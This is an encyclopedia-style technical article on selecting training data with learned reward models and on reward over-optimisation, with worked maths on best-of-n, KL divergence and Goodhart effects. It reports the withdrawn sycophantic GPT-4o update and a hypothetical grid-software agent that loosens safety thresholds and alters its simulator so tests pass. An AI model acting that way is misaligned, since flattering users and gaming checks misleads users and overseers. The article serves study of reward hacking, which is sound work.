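# Optimistic data selection and over-optimisation against learned reward models

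## Learned rewards and the choice of what to train on

Optimistic data selection is a family of machine learning practices in which a developer generates more material than training needs, scores it with an imperfect measure of quality, and keeps or trains on whatever scored best. The material may be answers from a language model, a simulated robot's attempts at a task, or whole trained models. The measure is often a neural network fitted to human judgements. Because it is imperfect, picking the highest scores brings in overrated items along with good ones, an effect that decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. If a method optimises strongly enough for high scores, it can cause what researchers call over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising while the real quality of the system falls.

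"Optimistic data selection" is a description of what these practices have in common, not the name of an algorithm. Practitioners mostly know the methods by other names, such as rejection sampling or best-of-n.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The system being trained is a policy, a probability distribution over outputs or actions given an input. For a language model, the input is a prompt $x$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible response $y$. A trajectory is one complete response, or run of actions by a robot or game player.

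Classical reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, takes the reward as given, such as the score in a video game. Nobody can write down a comparable formula for a good summary or a graceful backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the policy's reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared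 with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

A network that scores trajectories in this way is a reward model. The usual recipe for fitting one goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

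$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. Elo ratings in chess predict the chance of winning from a rating gap in much the same way. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

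Because only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2 therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues did this by giving the human-written summaries an average score of 0. Annotators also normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone do not determine how scores on different prompts relate.

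The fitted score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers care about, and there are several reasons to expect errors in it. People disagree about quality, and even the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time when they judged the same pairs. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course that a single number also has to cover honesty, tone, length and much else. The comparisons are also unevenly spread. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates this with a fitted reward curve whose confidence band widens where there are few comparisons.

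Tests on new prompts give an idea of how large the errors are. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one correct answer among four. The best model averaged 84.1 points over six domains. On prompts with an exact constraint, such as a ban on the letter "u", it picked the correct answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its scores are therefore useful, but a training method that relies on them will encounter many wrong answers with high scores.

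### Generate, score, select, update

The methods share a cycle. The current policy generates candidates, the reward model scores them, and a rule determines which ones to train on and how much weight each gets. Training shifts the policy towards those candidates, and the updated policy then generates the next ones.

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to choose training data with a learned reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as generating several answers to each prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and then fine-tuning the original model on the top answers as if people had written them. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates and scores answers the same way, but gives the user the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without any further training.

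| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One rule keeps the best answer to each prompt, which gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Another keeps the five highest-scoring answers in the table. It selects two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, which raises the average score of the training set from 0.76 to 0.78. The higher average doesn't show that the data are better. If the reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the low scores on prompt 5 may reflect only an arbitrary offset, in which case the rule dropped that prompt for no good reason.

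Reinforcement learning follows the same cycle but need not discard any answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over many updates, this can favour high-scoring answers far more strongly than a single round of selecting the top scorers.

When optimisation is repeated, it also matters whether the reward model is updated between rounds. In the scheme of Stiennon and colleagues, people can compare samples from the latest policy, and the reward model then learns from those comparisons before the next round of optimisation. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A frozen reward model gets no new judgements to correct its errors, so the same errors remain in every round.

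Selection can also act on groups of outputs. *RISED* (2026), a method for training one policy across several environments, generates twice as many groups of attempts at each step as the update will use, then keeps half. Each group holds several attempts at one prompt, so the method keeps or discards good and bad attempts together. The factor of two is a compromise to limit compute, because the method has to generate attempts before it can score them.

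Other methods choose prompts before the policy has answered them. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses a second network to predict how useful each question in a random pool will be for training, and takes the question with the highest prediction. With a small probability it picks a question at random instead, so that training still covers questions the network rates poorly. The network predicts learning value rather than answer quality, but its predictions are still estimates, so taking the highest one favours questions whose value it overestimates.

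Developers also select among complete policies when they choose which of a training run's saved versions, or checkpoints, to release. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert cites the open language model Olmo 3. Its developers released a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of others that did best on chat benchmarks graded by a language model.

### Two senses of optimism

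A selection rule can be optimistic, even if nobody intended it to be, because it picks the highest estimate without allowing for error in the estimates. Rejection sampling and best-of-n do this when they treat a score of 0.9 as better than one of 0.8.

In the other sense, the optimism is deliberate, and the rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose answer A has an estimated value of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and answer B has an estimated value of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20. A has the higher estimate, but adding the uncertainty puts B ahead by 0.90 to 0.85. The argument for the bonus is that B might turn out to be excellent, and trying it is a way to find out. That argument holds only if someone checks the result. If the chosen item goes straight into the training set without a new judgement, the bonus favours doubtful items without adding any knowledge about them. A pessimistic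 rule subtracts the uncertainty, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.50.

Some rules use uncertainty without being optimistic. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. This rule selects for disagreement, regardless of whether a clip seems good. It was also a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats such rules as experimental design, where the aim is to learn the most from a limited number of questions. *Data Agent* (2026) is less closely related. It learns to choose training examples using a signal that combines their difficulty with the model's uncertainty about its own predictions, not about the value of a scored output.

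### Over-optimisation, overfitting and the gold reward

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so a developer can detect the problem by applying the same measure to held-out data. This check does not detect over-optimisation, because the fault is in the measure itself. As Lambert explains, the policy really has become better at earning the proxy reward, including on prompts it has never seen. The two problems can be linked, though, since a reward model that has overfitted the comparisons it was trained on gives the policy more errors to exploit.

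Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. If the proxy reward rises by 2 while true quality rises by 1, the proxy overstates the improvement, but training is still helping.

An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that such a run can look healthy. The training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and according to Lambert's lecture, this signal overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in side-by-side trials. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model endorsed almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

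The proxy's own curve doesn't show the turning point, so an experiment needs a gold reward, a better measure that plays no part in the selection. Human judgement could serve, but tracing a whole curve takes many judgements at many stages of training. In an early alternative, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human in some runs with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score in the game or simulation. The policy never saw that score, so the researchers could use it afterwards to check what the policy had achieved. Language models have no built-in score, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the human.

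A cheaper check is to split the human comparisons in half, fit a reward model to each half, train the policy on one model and track its score on the other. Anthropic did this in 2022. The method catches errors specific to one half of the data. It is much weaker against a preference that all the annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, because both reward models will have learned it.

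### KL divergence

To plot true quality against the amount of optimisation, researchers need a number for the horizontal axis, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the policy it started from, $\pi_0$. For each possible output, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the output has become. Then average those logarithms, weighting each by the output's probability under the new policy:

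$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy can give only a short answer or a long one, and training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 90%. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy gave only long answers, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Much larger values arise when training makes a rare output common. If the share of long answers rose from 1% to 99%, the divergence would be about 4.5 nats.

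The divergence doesn't measure quality. A policy that moved to 90% short answers would also be 0.37 nats from the start, whichever kind of answer readers prefer. It also isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because measuring from the old policy to the new one gives 0.51 nats in the same example. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. For best-of-n, though, a standard formula gives it directly from $n$.

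KL divergence is also used to limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty, $\beta \ln[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, whose average over the policy's own responses is $\beta$ times the divergence. A summary that had become ten times more probable than at the start thus lost $2.3\beta$ from its score. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training.

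## Why the highest-scoring items are overrated

An unbiased score's errors average out to zero over many items, but the item with the highest score is still likely to be overrated, because an error in its favour helps an item reach the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

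The winner's curse in auctions has the same cause. Several bidders estimate the value of one item, such as an oil lease, and whoever overestimates it most tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives both curses from one rule and gives an example in which ten bidders each offer exactly what they think the lease is worth. If one of them has a perfect estimate, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

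An inflated estimate doesn't make the choice a bad one. Smith and Winkler's three options were all worth the same, so the analyst could not have picked better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, defines regret as the value lost by not choosing the best option, so regret depends only on which option the experimenter selects. Larger differences in value between options make the best one easier to find and its estimate less misleading. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, when true values are spaced 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

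### How much of a high score is real

Suppose an answer's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$. Value and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The expected true value of an answer is then a fixed fraction of its score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

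The remainder $V - \lambda S$ has covariance $\sigma_V^2 - \lambda(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2) = 0$ with the score. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Arbuzov calls $\lambda$ the reliability of the score. A rule that picks answers by score alone uses no other information about them, so the value of the answer it picks is also, on average, $\lambda$ times its score.

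The highest score among $n$ candidates averages $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}$, where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of value and error, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give $m_n$ as about 1.03 for $n = 4$ and 1.77 for $n = 16$. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of $1.77 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.50, but an average true value of about 1.25.

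The score is therefore twice as high as it should be, but selection has still helped a lot. An answer picked at random is worth 0 on average, and perfect scores would have found one worth 1.77. Errors as large as the real differences between answers reduce the possible gain by less than a third. With 256 candidates, the expected score is about 4.00 and the expected value about 2.00. In this model, drawing more candidates widens the gap between score and value but never lowers the value.

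Selection can do harm even here if the candidates are, on average, worse than what they would replace. The formula pulls each score towards the candidates' average, which need not be zero. Suppose four proposed changes to a system come from a source whose changes have an average effect of −1, with the same variances as before. The highest-scoring of the four has an expected measured effect of 0.46. A change with that score has an expected true effect of −0.27, so a developer who adopts it should expect to make the system worse.

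Hu and Tang found conditions like these when Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When Hu and Tang picked the winning rewrite by its score on 16 test questions, its true advantage over the average rewrite in its group was only 1 to 51% of the measured advantage. For a single round of selection, the Gaussian formula predicted this share fairly well, with an average error of about 6 percentage points across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions.

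### Heavy-tailed errors

High scores are less reliable when errors are more prone to extremes than true values are. When value and error are both normal with equal variances, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value near 5 and an error near 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of larger values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. When only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error.

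*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the answers above the selection threshold returns to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that extreme optimisation achieves nothing, since the selected answers are on average neither better nor worse than random ones.

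Even under a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while nearly all its answers stay as they were. Suppose the starting policy's chance of producing an output with a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.15 nats. One output in $10^{18}$ scores above a million, and raising the share of those to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but increases the divergence by only 0.0003 nats. Rarer and more extreme outputs can give the same gain with even less divergence.

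Best-of-$n$ is less exposed to this problem because it can make no output more than $n$ times as probable. With $n = 16$, the probability of a one-in-a-billion output rises to at most 16 in a billion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the best-of-$n$ reward grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. For trained policies, they propose limiting Rényi divergence rather than KL divergence. Rényi divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more strongly, and in their experiments it kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement.

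It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. Using the best of these strings in 1% of its responses would move a policy more than 13 nats from its starting point but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it doesn't rule out rarer extremes.

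Yet Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, which light-tailed errors cannot produce if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that the outputs with the most inflated scores tend to be bad.

### Errors that come with low quality

Dependence between error and value can turn a useless selection rule into a harmful one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which true values are never negative and average 1, errors are heavy-tailed, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable items. As the selection threshold rises, the expected value of the selected items falls to zero, the lowest possible. If the errors were independent of value, it would return to 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that correlation does less damage when true values and errors are both normal.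 The expected value then keeps rising with the threshold as long as true values vary more than errors do.

Unfamiliar outputs are a likely source of harmful dependence between a reward model's errors and the true quality of answers. The model has seen few comparisons involving such outputs, so its errors on them are larger, and they may also be worse answers. Suppose one familiar answer is worth 0.5 and is scored exactly. Another 20 answers are unfamiliar and worth −0.5 each, and their scores have unbiased, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among the 20 averages about 1.37. At least one of them outscores the familiar answer 97% of the time, and the selected answer is then 1 point worse. Selection does harm here even though each score is unbiased and the errors have light tails, because it compares one exact score with the highest of 20 noisy ones.

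Errors can also be systematic where the data are thin. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with noiseless data in which the outcome depends on the level of a treatment. The fitted model passes the usual checks for accuracy, stability and calibration, but it has the wrong shape. It recommends the maximum level, where the true outcome is zero. If the true best level is 80% of the maximum, the model predicts an outcome there 90% as good as the best possible. The model is accurate on average over the levels in the data, but the optimiser picks a level where the model's prediction is badly wrong.

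The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. As optimisation moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, the score comes to depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

### Rare exploits

An error can be too rare to matter in ordinary testing and still determine which outputs are selected. Suppose 99 outputs in 100 have a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one in 100 is an exploit, an output with a true value of −2 that always gets the top score because of a flaw in the reward model.

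Best-of-$n$ returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the $n$ candidates. The chance that none appears is $0.99^n$, and in that case the procedure returns the best of $n$ correctly scored outputs. The expected value is therefore

$$0.99^n\, m_n - 2\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected value if there is none | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
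| 4 | 4% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.34 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.83 | −1.63 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.22 with 13 candidates. By about 80 candidates, the procedure does no better than picking an output at random. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises the value of the best honest output by only about 1 but makes an exploit almost certain.

Testing this reward model's accuracy on random pairs of outputs would do little to reveal the problem, because it would pick the better output about 98% of the time. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, best-of-$n$ would still become no better than a random pick, but only at a little over 10,000 candidates.

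The damage also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculated exact results for a policy with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, low-quality outputs, best-of-$n$ first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then converges on the rarest output, which is worth 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start as selection favours that output more, so a developer could not avoid the harm by stopping early.

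### Must every imperfect proxy fail?

Unlike the proxies in these examples, some imperfect proxies don't fail however hard a method optimises them. As Wahi points out, a constant offset makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-$n$ picks the same answer as it would with the true reward. Selection goes wrong when the wrong items get high scores, and the average size of the errors is a poor guide to whether that happens.

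For the same reason, distance from the starting policy is an imperfect guide to how exposed a policy is to the proxy's error. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely under the starting policy and equally worthless, and the proxy overrates the second. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the start by favouring the first output, which cuts the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%. Another moves only 0.013 nats but is more exposed to the error, because it raises that share to 40%.

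Optimisation can also run out of useful information without becoming harmful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat possible responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then ask how much a policy can gain from $M$ pairwise comparisons if it may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The gain cannot exceed

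$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithmic term, moving further cannot raise this ceiling. If $p$ is 1%, the ceiling with 300,000 comparisons is about 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to about 4.7. The formula limits the possible gain, so by itself it does not predict a decline.

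*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving the stronger claim. In its model, a developer gives an agent a proxy reward for outcomes, meaning whole courses of events. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could prevent them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

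They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best that a policy can do with no information about the environment or the developer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, would probably just fall over, which is useless but does little damage. The lower baseline is the result of expertly maximising a reward that has nothing to do with those wishes. To keep expected performance at or above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

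$$I(r^*; \hat r) \geq \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

The divergence is between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are $V^\dagger$ and $q$, where $q$ is slightly above the value of the lower baseline. $p_{\max}$ measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p_{\max}$ is the largest of these averages. When $p_{\max}$ is small, most outcomes that the developer has marked as good will be unattainable, so the proxy must identify a great many good outcomes for the agent to find one it can reach.

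With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p_{\max}$ of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not impossible number. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements in practice. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the developer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

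The theorem also rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent maximises the proxy fully, using complete knowledge of its environment.
- The developer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about that environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.
- Those rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is the hardest to accept for a learned reward model. Under it, learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one, yet a reward model is useful only because it generalises between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a reward, with no generalisation between groups. They argue that the bound could remain just as large, since similar outcomes are often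 attainable or unattainable together. The other assumptions also fit ordinary data selection poorly, because best-of-16 is far from full maximisation and a developer who collects new comparisons during training is no longer using a fixed proxy.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaced both baselines. The higher one became the value that people would obtain if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one became the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Under this definition, a robot that breaks a vase does harm, but an agent causes a catastrophe only if it undoes much of what past human activity has achieved.

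Marklund and colleagues' original paper also contains a result in favour of imperfect proxies, which they call Goldilocks' law. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. The result requires that some of these policies do better than others in the true environment. Then, for any positive amount of information about the true reward, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount and a level of optimisation at which the agent beats the higher baseline. In their model, a proxy that would be catastrophic under full maximisation can therefore be useful under weaker optimisation.

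## How the level of optimism is set and measured

Every selection method has a setting for how strongly it selects for high scores. In best-of-$n$ it is the number of candidates, and in reinforcement learning it is usually the weight of a KL penalty. To compare methods, a developer can convert most of these settings to one scale, the KL divergence in nats between the policy after selection and the policy before it.

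### Best-of-n and top fractions

To find the divergence for best-of-$n$, replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the policy's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of $n$ falls below $u$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for a winner,

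$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 4.55 for $n = 256$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is exact if candidates never tie, but it overstates the divergence when the policy gives the same response more than once. For example, if a policy can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is usually tiny for long responses. It is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the formula for $n = 16$ is off by less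 than 0.005 nats.

A filter that keeps the top fraction $q$ of answers makes each of them $1/q$ times as probable, so its divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, or 1.39 nats for the top quarter. Best-of-4 also keeps one answer in four, but its divergence is less than half as large, because a mediocre answer is selected whenever the other three are worse. About 32% of the answers it selects come from outside the top quarter. Best-of-$n$ needs $n = 10$ to reach the divergence of a top-quarter filter.

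A filter that pools answers to different prompts can drop some prompts entirely, which also adds to the divergence. Dropping one of two equally common prompts adds 0.69 nats without improving the answers to the other.

### KL penalties and exponential weighting

A training method with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

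$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward, and $Z_\beta(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy $\pi_\beta$ maximises the objective because, for any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \ln Z_\beta$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_\beta$, and that divergence is zero only when the two policies match.

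Statisticians call $\pi_\beta$ an exponentially tilted distribution. The coefficient $\beta$ acts as a temperature, and $1/\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. If two answers start equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 1/3$.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the untilted policy. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.5 nats on a prompt where $\sigma = 1$ and 2 nats where $\sigma = 2$. A developer can instead set a KL budget, the maximum divergence allowed. The policy with the highest average score within that budget is also a tilted one,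 with $\beta$ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

The table compares the methods at equal divergence for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The number in brackets is the average score of the selected answers.

| Divergence | Best-of-$n$ | Top fraction kept | KL penalty $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 nats | 4 (1.03) | 53% (0.75) | 0.89 (1.13) |
| 1.84 nats | 16 (1.77) | 16% (1.52) | 0.52 (1.92) |
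| 4.55 nats | 256 (2.83) | 1.1% (2.65) | 0.33 (3.02) |

Tilting gives the highest average proxy reward in every row because no other policy with the same divergence has a higher average. The figures are for the ideal tilted policy. A real training run only approximates that policy, and the developer has to measure the divergence the run reaches.

Nobody can compute $Z_\beta$ for a language model, since that would mean scoring every possible response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates the tilted policy without training, by drawing $n$ responses and picking one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. A very small $\beta$ turns this into ordinary best-of-$n$, and a very large one makes all $n$ responses equally likely to be picked. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted policy from this approximation is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$.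 At $\beta = 0.5$, the bound is 0.09 nats with 16 responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same bound requires about 64,000, because a strongly tilted policy puts much of its probability on responses too rare to appear in a small sample.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposed Best-of-Poisson, a variant with only one setting. It runs best-of-$n$ with the number of candidates set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When the rewards are percentiles, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same average reward.

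### The link to risk-seeking

The maximum of the penalised objective, $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$, is also a standard way to value a gamble for someone who likes risk. A gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability has an average payoff of 0.5, but the formula gives a value of 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.86 when $\beta = 0.2$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the value approaches 1, the higher payoff.

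*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this objective to train cooperating agents. Such agents can settle on a safe but poor joint plan because each adapts to its partners' early mistakes. Agents that valued actions closer to their best case coordinated more reliably on the paper's benchmarks. Optimism makes sense there because partners can learn to do better. If high scores come from a reward model's errors, there is no better outcome to reach, and the same objective makes the errors more common.

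### Adding or subtracting uncertainty

The optimistic bonus for uncertainty and the pessimistic deduction both use the rule "estimate + $k$ × uncertainty", with a positive $k$ for the bonus and a negative $k$ for the deduction. Suppose item A has an estimated value of 1.0 ± 0.1 and item B has 0.9 ± 0.5. B has the higher score at $k = 1$ (1.4 against 1.1 for A), while A has the higher score at $k = -1$ (0.9 against 0.4 for B). The choice switches from A to B once $k$ exceeds 0.25.

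The risk-seeking formula contains a similar bonus. For a normally distributed value with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it gives $m + s^2/(2\beta)$, so B scores higher than A once $\beta$ falls below 1.2. The bonus appears only if the developer averages over the uncertainty about each item. Exponentially weighting the estimates alone would favour A at every temperature $\beta$.

Unlike the other settings, $k$ does not correspond to a particular divergence from the starting policy. If A and B were equally likely before selection, choosing either one gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, so $k = 1$ and $k = -1$ make opposite choices but are equally far from the starting policy. The coefficient changes the ranking, and $n$, $q$ or $\beta$ determines how strongly the method follows that ranking. A positive $k$ suits methods that collect new feedback, while the pessimistic version of best-of-$n$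 in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corresponds to a negative $k$.

### Why equal divergence need not mean equal harm

Two methods can follow the same ranking and move the policy equally far, yet differ greatly in how many exploits they select. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 4 standard deviations above average, and the other scores are normally distributed. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, exploits make up 0.6% of the answers kept by a top-16% filter, 1.6% of those returned by best-of-16 and about 16% of those from the tilted policy.

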